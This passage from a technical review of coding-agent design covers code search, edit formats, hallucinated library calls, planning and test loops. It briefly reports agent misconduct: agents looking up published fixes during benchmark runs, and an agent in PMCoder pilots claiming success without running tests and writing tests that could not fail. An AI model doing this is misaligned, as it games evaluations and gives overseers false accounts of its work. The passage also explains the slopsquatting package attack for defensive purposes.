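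A shell is therefore enough for a capable model to start with, and developers should add tools, like rules, only to fix failures they have seen in the logs. When they test a new tool, they should also rerun the agent without it, because with only 45 tasks Liu and Han would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

### Finding the relevant code

Search tools differ in what counts as a match. A language server is the program behind an editor's "go to definition" command. A code graph stores functions and files as points and their calls and imports as links. An embedding represents text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

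| Method | What it could find for the discount bug | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Every line containing `apply_discount` | The issue never mentions the name, or the word is too common |
| Syntax-tree query | The definition of `apply_discount` | Several functions share the name |
| Language server | Every call to this particular function | The program chooses the function only at run time |
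| Code graph | Functions that reach it through other functions | Edits make the graph out of date |
| Embeddings | Code related to "the customer paid too much" | Similar code that has nothing to do with the bug |

Text search needs no preparation and always reflects the current files, so it suits an agent that keeps editing. The structural methods are most useful once the agent has a name to start from, as when AutoCodeRover searched for `ModelChoiceField`. Embeddings, which Agentless used for its text-similarity search, help before that point, when the issue describes only a symptom.

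An accident in Liu and Han's experiment suggests that current models do not depend much on dedicated text-search tools. OpenCode downloads its search program when first used, so its search tools failed in runs without internet access, though the models still had the shell. On the easier tasks, the broken version scored about two points lower with one Qwen model and two points higher with another.

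Finding the right code is also only part of repairing it. Smytzek and colleagues gave five repair agents a diagnosis of each failure, listing the conditions and values that separated failing test runs from passing ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of resolved issues rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. When the researchers reduced the diagnosis to code locations, most of the gain disappeared. They computed the diagnoses from the benchmark's own tests, which an agent would not normally have, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty would remain even with perfect localisation.

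Web search can invalidate a benchmark score by letting agents look up the solution. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. They discarded those results and blocked the network.

### Writing the edit

Once the model knows what to change, it has to express the change in a form that the harness can apply. Suppose `pricing.py` contains these lines, with the bug on line 2:

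```text
1  def apply_discount(price, amount):
2      return price + amount
3
4  def add_delivery(price, amount):
5      return price + amount
```

**Whole file.** The model writes out the complete new file. Aider's *Editing format*, a guide to an open-source coding tool, describes this as the easiest format for a model, but it uses many tokens and limits the size of the files that the model can edit. The typical failure is an abridged file:

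```python
def apply_discount(price, amount):
    return price - amount

# ... rest of the file unchanged ...
```

Saving this would delete `add_delivery`. Models can leave out code in other formats too. In a test reported in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, GPT-4 Turbo used such placeholder comments on 12 tasks with search-and-replace and on 4 with unified diffs.

In **search-and-replace**, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new text. Here, a search for `return price + amount` matches both line 2 and line 5. A tool that edits the first match would be right only by luck. If the intended change were on line 5, it would break `apply_discount`. A stricter tool returns an error, and the model can try again with the `def` line included in the search text. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 reference edits to this format, and 11 failed, all because the search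 text matched more than one place.

**Unified diff.** The model lists removed and added lines under a header with line numbers. The following diff should have 2 in its header but has 5:

```diff
@@ -5 +5 @@
-    return price + amount
+    return price - amount
```

The removed line matches line 5 exactly, so the patch program applies the edit and the shop starts subtracting delivery charges. A diff normally includes a few unchanged lines around the edit. If this diff had included the line `def apply_discount(price, amount):`, the program would have detected that line 5 was the wrong place.

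Models are poor at producing these numbers. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each format and averaged its pass@1 over five editing benchmarks. It scored 57.1% writing out all the code, 33.2% with standard unified diffs and 54.4% with diffs that located the change by its surrounding text. Their patch program placed the standard diffs by line number alone, which is stricter than usual practice. Diffs that replaced whole functions reached 57.3%, so a compact format need not reduce accuracy.

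An edit can also go wrong because the file has changed since the model read it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, prepared 640 correct edits and then altered the files' indentation or shifted their lines. Exact search-and-replace succeeded only 17.6% of the time, but every failure produced an error that an agent could respond to. Unified diffs also failed without damaging the files. Edits located only by line range, as in SWE-agent, silently corrupted 99.1% of files when the lines had shifted by one. SWE-agent reduced this risk by showing the renumbered file after every edit, but its syntax check would not catch valid code in the wrong place.

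Search-and-replace tools can avoid errors by accepting approximate matches. In Althoubi's tests, this raised the success rate to 97.7%, but the other 2.3% of edits were silently applied in the wrong place. Among edits with several separate parts, 39% were misplaced this way.

The harness can also label each line with a short code computed from its content, which the model then cites in its edit. If the line has changed, the code no longer matches and the harness rejects the edit. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, _can1357 (2026) changed only the edit tool. According to *Hashline Edit Format*, which summarises the test, Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with a patch format and 68.3% with line codes. The tasks were small planted faults, such as a swapped operator, so the result mostly measures whether the edit reached the right place and is weaker evidence about difficult repairs.

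Search-and-replace that requires exactly one match is a sensible default for editing existing files. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write reproduction tests, uses search-and-replace because it avoids line numbers and, unlike formats that replace whole functions, can change imports and constants. Writing the whole file is still suitable for new or very short files.

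## Finding the right API and calling it correctly

An edit can change the right line and still fail because the new code calls a function that does not exist. Most programs use libraries, which are collections of code that others have written for reuse. A library's application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions and classes it offers, with the arguments they take and the results they return. Programmers also use the term for the interfaces through which an agent reaches its tools, such as the `edit_file` definition above. A harness designer can change those tool interfaces freely, but a library's maintainers control its API, and the generated code has to match the version that the project has installed.

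### Why library calls go wrong

A model writes most library calls from memory, and sometimes it produces a plausible name that never existed. In *ToolCoder*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found CodeGen-2B, a small model of the time, calling a `count` function that the numerical library NumPy does not have. In other cases the call was correct in an earlier version of the library. One task in *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of version-specific problems, is to make a plot with version 0.13.0 of the library seaborn. That version takes the arguments `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, but GPT-4o mini used the older `bw`.

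Private libraries are even harder for models to use, because a company's internal code isn't in their training data. CodeGen-2B chose a wrong API in over 26% of its programs for public libraries and over 90% of those for private ones.

Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, counted such errors in 100 Python files that models had written for LangChain, AutoGen and similar frameworks. They found at least one in 84 of the files and 228 in all:

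| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | 93 | Importing `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, though it is in `langchain_openai` |
| Missing import | 79 | Using AutoGen without importing it |
| Invented import | 28 | Importing `OpenAIGym` from `openai`, which has no such class |
| Outdated import | 17 | Following the old `openai` interface instead of the current one |
| Unused import | 11 | Importing `requests` and never calling it |

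The most common error was importing the right component from the wrong place. Majdoub and colleagues chose these frameworks because they change quickly, so 84% is too high an estimate for ordinary code. An unused import also breaks nothing. But newer models make the same mistake. GPT-5.2 wrote a LangChain program of about 60 lines with three imports that no longer worked.

More recent training data would not solve the whole problem. Most of the 328 tasks in GitChameleon 2.0 use library versions from 2021 to 2023, which the models had probably seen in training, and the prompt names the version. The best models of mid-2025 still solved only 48% to 51% of the tasks with a single answer. They had learned several versions of the same library and could not reliably distinguish them.

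### ToolCoder and CodeAgent

ToolCoder was an early attempt to let a model look up a function while writing code. Zhang and colleagues needed training examples that contained searches, so they had ChatGPT add searches to about 60,000 existing Python functions. For the code `np.reshape(A, (-1, 2))`, for example, ChatGPT would insert a search call just before the function name. The call held a query, "Gives a new shape to an array without changing its data", and the answer, `np.reshape`. They kept an example only if deleting the searches restored the original code and each answer matched the function that followed it. They then trained the 350-million and 2-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen on the remaining 53,000 examples.

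When the trained model is about to choose a function, it writes a special marker and a query. The surrounding program pauses generation, runs the search, inserts the top result and lets the model continue. For public libraries, the program searches a few programming websites. For private ones, it ranks documentation entries by how well their words match the query. Once the code is complete, the program deletes the searches from it.

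Zhang and colleagues report that ToolCoder beat earlier API-focused methods across five benchmarks by an average of at least 6.21 percentage points in pass@1 and 9.64 in pass@10. The smaller ToolCoder model averaged 15.10% in pass@1, against 8.89% for the best earlier method. The pass@10 figure applies only to the larger model, as the smaller one gained about 5.3 points on average. GPT-3.5 had a higher average pass@1 than either model, without using a search tool.

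On the NumPy benchmark, training raised the small model's pass@1 from 18.5% to 33.8% with the search tool switched off, and switching it on added less than two points. Most of the benefit apparently came from learning to describe the needed function before naming it. Two of the benchmarks used renamed copies of NumPy and pandas to imitate private libraries. On these, the model depended on the documentation search, and neither model size reached 7%.

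*CodeAgent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) put search into separate tools that an unmodified model could call. In its benchmark, the model writes 101 functions and classes from real Python projects, and the new code must work with the rest of the project. The agent can search the web and the project's documentation, look up where the project defines a name, and format and run code. With GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate rose from 21.8% without tools to 34.7% when the model chose the tools freely, and to 37.6% when the harness set their order.

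The researchers then removed one tool at a time from a GPT-3.5 agent that had solved 31 tasks. It solved eight fewer without the name lookup, which it had used most, more than twice per task. It solved four fewer without documentation search, three fewer without web search, and one fewer without either the formatter or the code runner. The small drop without the code runner is weak evidence against running code, because the model used that tool only about once every five tasks. For code that has to fit into an existing project, the project's own definitions seem to be the most useful reference.

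### Four ways to catch a renamed function

Suppose the shop keeps its rounding rules in a private library called `shopmoney`. Version 2 renamed `round_price` to `round_amount` and added an argument for the number of decimal places. A model working from an old example writes:

```python
def apply_discount(price, discount):
    return shopmoney.round_price(price - discount)
```

The agent can search the documentation for "round a price" before writing the call. The search would return the entry for `round_amount(value, places)`, perhaps with a note about the old name. But it must cover the installed version, because the documentation for version 1 would make the mistaken call look correct.

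A search for `shopmoney.` in the codebase might find `shopmoney.round_amount(total, places=2)` in `invoice.py`. This gives the agent the new name and the shop's usual number of decimal places, which general documentation might omit. RepairAgent's search for similar calls serves the same purpose. Such a search can mislead the agent if the codebase still contains outdated calls.

A type checker, which examines code without running it, would report that `shopmoney` has no `round_price`, but only if it has a description of the library's functions and their types.

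A test that reaches this line would stop with an error that names the missing function. Tests can also catch mistakes that a type checker would accept. If the model corrects the name but writes `places=0`, the call is valid, but a discount of 20 on an item costing 99.99 gives 80 instead of 79.99. A test would catch this only if it checked the amount.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested how well type checkers detect invented library features in model-written code. The tools, mainly mypy and Pyright, caught between 14% and 85% of these errors, depending on the model and benchmark. After checking the errors by hand, the researchers estimated that even an ideal tool of this kind would catch at most 48.5% to 77%. Type checkers also raise false alarms. On GPT-4's answers to one benchmark, only about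 a third of the programs that Pyright flagged were wrong. The models in this study are old, but the limits of the method do not depend much on the model. For libraries without type information, *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a similar check that compares the calls in generated code with the names in the official documentation.

GitChameleon 2.0 allows a rough comparison between documentation and test feedback. GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% of the tasks unaided, 58.5% with retrieved documentation, and 63.4% when it could revise failed answers after seeing the error from one visible test. The retrieval system found only about half of the relevant documents, so better retrieval might close the gap. The visible test was written for the task, whereas a real project may have no test that runs the API call.

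### When documentation helps and when it misleads

A model may find the right page and still not follow it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the details of 270 recent API changes and asked for code that used them. One change removed `scipy.histogram` in favour of `numpy.histogram`. With only a short description of the change, about three-quarters of the programs used the new API, and 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% ran. The failures included old calls, wrong arguments and invented behaviour. Most of these models were small or dated, so current models would probably do better.

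Documentation seems better at preventing invented calls than at getting a model to make the right ones. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote code for a private library. Supplying the correct API information cut its rate of invented calls from 22.73% to 0.48%, but the model still used only 49% of the functions the tasks required. Additional training on the library raised that share to 66%.

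Majdoub and colleagues combined retrieved documentation with automatic checks and repairs. This reduced library errors by 38% to 55% across five models, including GPT-5, compared with simply prompting the same model. Coding agents would probably gain less, because they can already run code and read its errors.

An agent that can read the code may not need a description of it. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested this with descriptions of a project's own files. When they hid the source file, their best descriptions raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could read the source, Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 33 of 58 tasks from the issue alone and 29 with a short description added, a difference that could be due to chance. Long descriptions looked worse. In a smaller test, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 9 of 15 tasks without one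 and 4 with one, apparently because the description encouraged it to rewrite files that needed only a small change. The same should apply to most Python libraries, which install as readable source code, and opening the installed file also guarantees that the agent sees the right version.

An agent cannot learn a rule from source code that does not yet implement it. In another of Arman and Molybog's tests, the agent had to extend an access-control program so that rules applied in order of priority. The existing code applied them in the order they arrived. The agent failed all four attempts when given an automatic documentation tool's accurate description of the existing behaviour, and succeeded in all four when given a description of the intended rule. Outdated documents cause a similar problem. In *Codified Context* (2026), the developer reports at least two occasions when old project notes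 led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The project now includes a script that warns the agent when source files have changed but the notes about them have not.

With current models, the more common problem may be that they don't look for an API at all. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents established libraries and programming tasks that take much less code with those libraries. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of its runs. When it did search the library, it looked for names it already expected to find, so it missed features it did not remember. A prompt that told it to read the documentation and write as little code as possible made its programs simpler, but they passed no more tests. Across three models, programs written without any library passed 86.4% of the tests, against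 85.4% with one. These agents could mostly rebuild what they needed, but this leaves the project with more code to maintain.

When Orlanski and colleagues had Luna reason more, it read more library files and passed more tests. At the lowest of three reasoning settings, it read about 2 library files per task and passed 51.4% of the tests, and at the highest it read 15 and passed 84.5%. The extra reasoning probably helped in other ways too. Still, telling the agent to open the installed library before writing a call is an easy precaution, and the prompt should also state the library's version.

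### Invented packages

A model that invents a package name creates a security risk as well as a bug. Developers install Python packages from a public registry called PyPI and JavaScript packages from one called npm, and anyone can register an unused name on either. An attacker can therefore ask models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malware under those names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack slopsquatting, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). An agent that installs packages by itself makes the attack easier, because the malicious code then runs in the agent's own environment. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that the code could steal data there.

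Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so open models have improved much more, at least judging by the only one Churilov tested. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package under any of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

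Attacks using these names seem uncommon so far. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov tested single answers without search tools, so an agent that checks its dependencies may do better. The error rate also depends on the wording of the request. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that coding models small enough to run locally invented packages in 0% to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of tasks designed to provoke the error.

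Checking names against the registry catches packages that do not exist, but it can also reject correct imports, because the import name can differ from the package name. For example, `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list because they were correct imports of this kind. The check also fails once an attacker registers a made-up name, since the package then exists. A harness is safer if it allows only packages that the project already lists as dependencies and asks the user before installing anything else.

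## Planning a repair and revising the plan

Correct calls to existing functions take care of individual edits. A repair usually needs several actions, and the agent has to order them and change the order when a result is unexpected. Papers on coding agents use the word "planning" for at least four different things:

| What the plan contains | Example from the discount bug |
|---|---|
| A written list of steps | Find `apply_discount`, write a failing test, change the sign, run the tests |
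| A hypothesis about the cause | The function adds the discount instead of subtracting it |
| A dependency plan for edits | If `apply_discount` changes, `invoice.py` must change too |
| A search over alternative attempts | Try one fix in `pricing.py` and another in `invoice.py`, then keep the better one |

An agent can follow sensible steps based on a wrong hypothesis, or have the right hypothesis and overlook a caller. The hypothesis probably matters most, given how much a ready-made diagnosis helped Claude Haiku 4.5 in the experiment described earlier. Most research on planning deals with the other three, because a harness can do part of that work.

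### Planning edits across files

*CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane et al., 2023) plans changes that spread through a codebase, such as migrating to a new version of a library. The user supplies the first edits or an instruction for them. Program analysis, not the model, then identifies what else may have to change.

CodePlan starts by building a graph of which code calls, imports, inherits from or otherwise uses which. Each item in its plan consists of a block of code, an instruction and a status, either pending or completed. For each pending item, it does the following:

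1. It extracts the block, along with the declarations of the class around it.
2. It adds related code and the earlier edits that made this one necessary.
3. It has GPT-4 rewrite the block and merges the result into the codebase.
4. It classifies the change and looks up which other blocks the change may affect. A new method signature affects every caller, for example, while a change inside the method affects callers only if it alters an object they can access.
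5. It adds the affected blocks to the plan as pending items.

When no edits are pending, a compiler or type checker checks the codebase, and any errors start another round. Suppose the shop adds a `currency` argument to `apply_discount`. CodePlan would add the calling function in `invoice.py` to the plan. If the model then gave that function a `currency` argument too, CodePlan would add that function's callers as well.

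Bairi and colleagues compared CodePlan with a loop that used the same model and context but made edits wherever the compiler or type checker reported an error. CodePlan brought five of six codebases to a valid state, and the loop brought none. In one company codebase, 151 blocks needed edits for a new logging library. CodePlan edited all of them, while the loop edited 82 and left 46 build errors. Error messages were a poor guide because many missing edits do not cause an error. In one Python project, the first edit added an argument with a default value, so the old calls were still valid. The type checker reported no errors, and the loop never made the remaining edits.

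That loop is now a weak baseline, because current agents can search for every caller of a function. CodePlan also needs to be given the first edit, which a bug report rarely provides. It therefore suits migrations, where most edits follow from the first few, better than bugs with an unknown cause.

### Searching over alternative attempts

An ordinary agent follows one path and can only undo a bad decision by making further edits. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, let the agent return to an earlier state and try something else. They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Each node in the tree is a state of the run, including the code, and each branch is an action. A separate model call, the value agent, scores each new state and explains the score. The harness then continues from the branch with the highest value of

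V(s, a) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α·e^(−β(d−1)) − γ·√d

V(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. N counts visits, so the second term favours rarely visited branches. The node's depth in the tree is d. The third term encourages variety near the start, and the last penalises long paths. C, α, β and γ are constants.

When the search returns to an earlier state, the agent also receives the value agent's explanation. On one issue in the mathematics library SymPy, the agent edited the code, ran some tests that passed and stopped. The value agent gave this attempt a low score because the tests had missed some cases. On its second attempt, the agent wrote tests for those cases, saw the tests fail and corrected the fix. Without such feedback, the agent often repeated nearly the same actions.

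The search ran for up to 100 iterations per issue. Several model calls then debated which of up to five finished patches to submit. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o resolved 31.0% of the tasks with the search and 25.7% without it, and the average gain across five models was about five points. The paper reports a 23% relative improvement, but it divides each gain by the new score. Dividing by the baseline gives about 30%. When at least one candidate patch was correct, choosing by the value agent's scores selected a correct one 73% of the time, and the debate selected one 84% of the time.

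Antoniades and colleagues did not compare the tree search with independent attempts using the same amount of compute, so the gain may come largely from trying more than once. Agentless did about as well on the same tasks with the same model by sampling many patches and filtering them, without a tree search.

### Whether agents follow a written plan

Many harnesses put a list of steps in the prompt and leave the model to follow it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 SWE-agent runs by four models to find out whether they do. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers measured compliance as

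(phases covered × phases in order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The first two terms are shares of the planned phases. Fidelity is the share of all phases that were planned, so it falls when the agent does things outside the plan. If a run finds the code, patches it and submits, its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

Without a plan, the models followed patterns presumably learned in training. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small kept much of the standard workflow and resolved only slightly fewer issues. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from reading code to patching it, and their results fell further.

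Agents did worse overall with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction, perhaps because they treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker because the model often wrote malformed tool calls when the plan changed. The models also did not follow some instructions. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first.

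Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved results for all four models, which suggests that a plan loses influence as the prompt grows. But perfect compliance is not a sensible goal. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy issues, and it followed the plan slightly more closely in its failed runs than in its successful ones.

The plan's author matters too. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B repair the code in Claude Code and varied only the source of the plan:

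| Source of the plan | Resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% and 56.0% in two setups |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% in both setups |

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the 15-point gain solely to the quality of the plan. However, the planner could explore the codebase for up to 500 turns before the smaller model began its 100 turns of repair. Claude's plans therefore probably included the fault's location and a hypothesis about it, not just a better order of steps.

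Training can provide part of the same benefit. After training on 576 successful runs that began with a plan, the 30-billion-parameter model resolved 52.8% without a written plan and 55.8% with a plan it wrote itself.

### Revising the plan from the record of the run

A plan written at the start cannot reflect what the agent learns later. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents PMCoder, which builds on mini-SWE-agent's loop. PMCoder keeps the plan and a memory of the run outside the model and uses each to update the other.

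The planner calls the model only once, at the start, to split the issue into sub-tasks and assign each to one of four phases: exploration, hypothesis, implementation or verification. After every step, it uses fixed rules to infer the current phase from the agent's command and stated reasoning. For example, reading files counts as exploration and editing them counts as implementation. The planner accepts a move to a later phase immediately but waits for repeated evidence before moving back to an earlier one.

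From the tenth step on, the planner treats the agent as stuck when any of these counts reaches its limit:

- 5 failed commands
- 6 edits to the same file
- 15 file reads without an edit
- 8 repeats of the same action

It then marks the current sub-task as failed and adds recovery steps, such as restoring the edited files and starting the fix again from clean code. It must wait eight steps before backtracking again, so that it does not replan constantly during a long run.

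The memory stores every message together with the files involved. For each retrieval, it always keeps the issue, the latest messages and the focus of the current sub-task. It fills the remaining space by scoring each older message v against the set S of messages already chosen:

g(v) = λ · rel(v) − (1 − λ) · max sim(v, u), over all u in S

Here rel(v) is the message's relevance, based half on shared words and half on how closely its files are connected to the current work. sim is how much the wording of two messages overlaps, and λ is 0.7. Suppose a repeated test failure from the discount bug has a relevance of 0.8 but a similarity of 0.9 to a message already in the set. It scores 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. A note about `invoice.py` with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so PMCoder would retrieve the note first.

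The plan also limits retrieval to 20,000 tokens during exploration and 12,000 during implementation. The harness adds a short selection, with the current phase and sub-task, to the latest tool result.

The last component addresses false reports of success. In pilot runs, Zhang and colleagues saw the agent print a success message without running a relevant test, and write tests that could not fail. PMCoder therefore uses a reproduction script that the same model wrote beforehand from the issue text alone. The harness keeps the script only if it reproduces the bug on the original code. It then reruns the script after edits, up to four times per run. While the script still reproduces the bug, the planner will not mark verification as complete, whatever the model reports. The agent can still submit its patch, because the check controls only the plan. Only 185 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified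 had a usable script.

With Qwen3-Coder-30B, PMCoder resolved an average of 167.3 issues over three runs, against 142.3 for the plain loop. Even its worst run (164) beat the loop's best (144). The researchers also tested planning and memory separately:

| Version | Average resolved | Gain over the plain loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 142.3 | |
| Planning only | 148.7 | 6.3 |
| Memory only | 150.7 | 8.3 |
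| Both | 167.3 | 25.0 |

The two separate gains add up to 14.7 issues, and the combination gained 10.3 more than that. This is good evidence that a planner and a memory work better when connected, but it does not show how much the reproduction check contributed. In one pair of runs, PMCoder gained 19 issues among the 185 with a script and 12 among the other 315, so the check probably helped but does not explain the whole gain.

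PMCoder gained less with other models, resolving 16 more issues than the plain loop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 14 more with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from a single comparison, and differences of about three points could be due to chance. The planner also helped little with the hardest issues. Of the 45 that human annotators expected to take over an hour, the plain loop resolved none in the run examined and PMCoder resolved two.

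### How a bad plan appears in a trajectory

A wrong plan can be hard to recognise because the agent looks busy carrying it out. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to resist contamination. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash had already resolved an issue in the automation tool Ansible. A method called SAGE then had a stronger model review the run and write a new plan, which placed a class in a file that did not exist. On the second run, the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch.

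The sign of trouble in this trajectory is a series of failed searches for something that only the plan mentions. The agent should have checked that the file existed and dropped the step when it did not. On the benchmark's Python tasks, SAGE's plans lowered DeepSeek-V3's resolve rate from 21.8% to 18.8% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 52.5% to 50.4%, but raised Gemini's from 13.2% to 18.2%. Advice about the next step alone, given when fixed rules detected trouble, helped all three models. It raised MiniMax-M2.5's rate to 58.0% on the same tasks and from 74.2% to 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The advice came from a stronger model, so these gains are not due to better timing alone.

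A plan can also go wrong at the reproduction step. *From Plan to Action* describes runs in which the agent wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then kept patching the code to satisfy it, getting the same test failure after each edit. The agent resolved some of these issues when it had no plan and skipped the test, although the researchers warn that the model may have memorized the fixes during training.

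In other runs the agent loses a correct hypothesis. In one Django issue, progress messages did not appear until a command had finished. Both PMCoder and the plain loop found the cause, a missing `flush()` method in the class that handles output. The plain loop later assumed, without being told, that it must not modify Django's core classes, and it patched the wrong file. PMCoder damaged the right file with a bad edit, but its planner prompted it to return to the clean version and its memory retrieved the earlier diagnosis. PMCoder resolved the issue in two of three runs, and the plain loop failed in all three.

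### Whether strong models need a planner

One view is that explicit planners mainly make up for weak models. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) supports this for graphics-processor code. Plans based on test feedback helped weaker models, plans without feedback made results worse, and the planner had little effect on strong models. In robotics, *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that a separate planning call to a current frontier model added time but brought no improvement.

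Even a simple to-do list can hurt an agent's performance. In *CP-Agent* (2025), which deals with programs for scheduling and similar puzzles, adding one reduced successful runs on hard problems from 52 of 60 to 45 and nearly tripled token use on easy problems. The list did help with three hard problems the agent had previously failed to solve.

The opposing view is that long tasks need a record outside the model, however strong the model is. The best evidence that planning does not simply lose value as models improve comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested five models on general assistant tasks. Its researchers had predicted that harness design would matter less for stronger models. Instead, of the three Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder tasks. The advantage of the multi-agent design, which included a planner, did not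 extend to the Google and OpenAI models, so the result may reflect how particular models were trained.

The two views concern different problems. A strong model needs less help choosing its next step, but its context window is still finite and it can lose track of an early finding. Consistent with this, PMCoder cut the share of runs that exhausted the context window from 6.7% to 3.0%. This result may not hold for frontier models, because Zhang and colleagues tested smaller models, mostly on issues that a person could fix within an hour.

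For an ordinary issue, a capable model probably needs only a short reminder to reproduce the bug and validate the fix. A separate planner is worth adding only if a comparison shows that the same model does better with it than without it. On longer work, the agent is safer saving its current hypothesis, failed attempts and unfinished edits outside the prompt. It should be able to revise that record when it finds that the code doesn't match, and it should count a step as finished only when a command or test has confirmed the result.

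## Running tests and using their results

Running code is the usual way to confirm that a step is finished, and most coding agents do it many times per task. How much this helps is less clear. In one 2026 experiment, two commercial agents resolved almost as many issues when they could not run the project's tests. In another, five agents resolved nearly 50% more issues with information from test runs. Much of the difference seems to come from who wrote the tests.

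### The loop on the discount bug

The agent begins by turning the customer's complaint into a reproduction test:

```python
def test_discount_lowers_price():
    assert apply_discount(100, 20) == 80
```

On the original code, this test fails with `assert 120 == 80`, which matches the complaint. The agent also has to check why a test fails. A test that stops with `ModuleNotFoundError` fails only because the environment lacks a package. *DPIAgent* (2026) prompts SWE-agent to reproduce the bug, write tests that fail on the current code and confirm that they fail as expected before submitting them.

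The agent then changes the plus to a minus and runs the new test together with the existing ones. The new test passes, but an old one now fails:

```text
test_invoice.py:14: in test_voucher
    assert invoice_total(50, voucher=5) == 45
E   assert 55 == 45
```

The agent has to judge what caused a failure like this. The edit could be wrong, other code could have relied on the bug, or the test could check for the old, faulty behaviour. Here a voucher of 5 should reduce a bill of 50 to 45, so the test is right and the agent should not change it. The agent then removes the negative-discount workaround from `invoice.py` and runs both tests again.

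Both now pass, and the agent can stop after one more check. The search procedure in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) runs each reproduction test with the patch and again without it, and checks that the tests execute the changed lines. A test that passes both times is no evidence that the patch works. Asking the agent to review its own patch again achieves less. In the same paper, agents verified their patches repeatedly, and 78% to 85% of the reviews led to no change in the code.

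Running tests requires someone to maintain an environment with the right language version and all the project's dependencies. The agent also has to wait for each run, and the output lengthens the prompt, so it makes sense to run the one or two relevant tests while editing and the wider suite at the end.

### Repairing a failed program or starting again

Early research on this loop used standalone functions. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues showed a model the result of running its program and had it explain the code line by line before correcting it. This raised accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on tasks that came with tests, but by only 2 to 3 points on database queries, which had no tests.

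Shinn, Cassano and colleagues introduced Reflexion the same year. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. With GPT-4, Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The model wrote its own tests, and this was a weakness on a second benchmark, MBPP, where wrong programs passed the tests more often and Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone.

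Both methods use extra model calls, which could instead be used for new attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared these options in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). With the same amount of compute, repairing a failed program was often only slightly better than sampling new ones, and sometimes no better. Repair worked better when a stronger model or a person explained the failure, so the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was the model's own explanation of its errors.

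If a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time regardless of earlier failures, and a round of repair uses as much compute, repair is worthwhile only if it fixes more than 30% of the failed programs. In practice the threshold is lower, because a fresh attempt is less likely to succeed on a problem where the first attempt failed. Repair also has an advantage in a large codebase, since an agent that starts again has to find the relevant code again.

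### Agents that may not run tests

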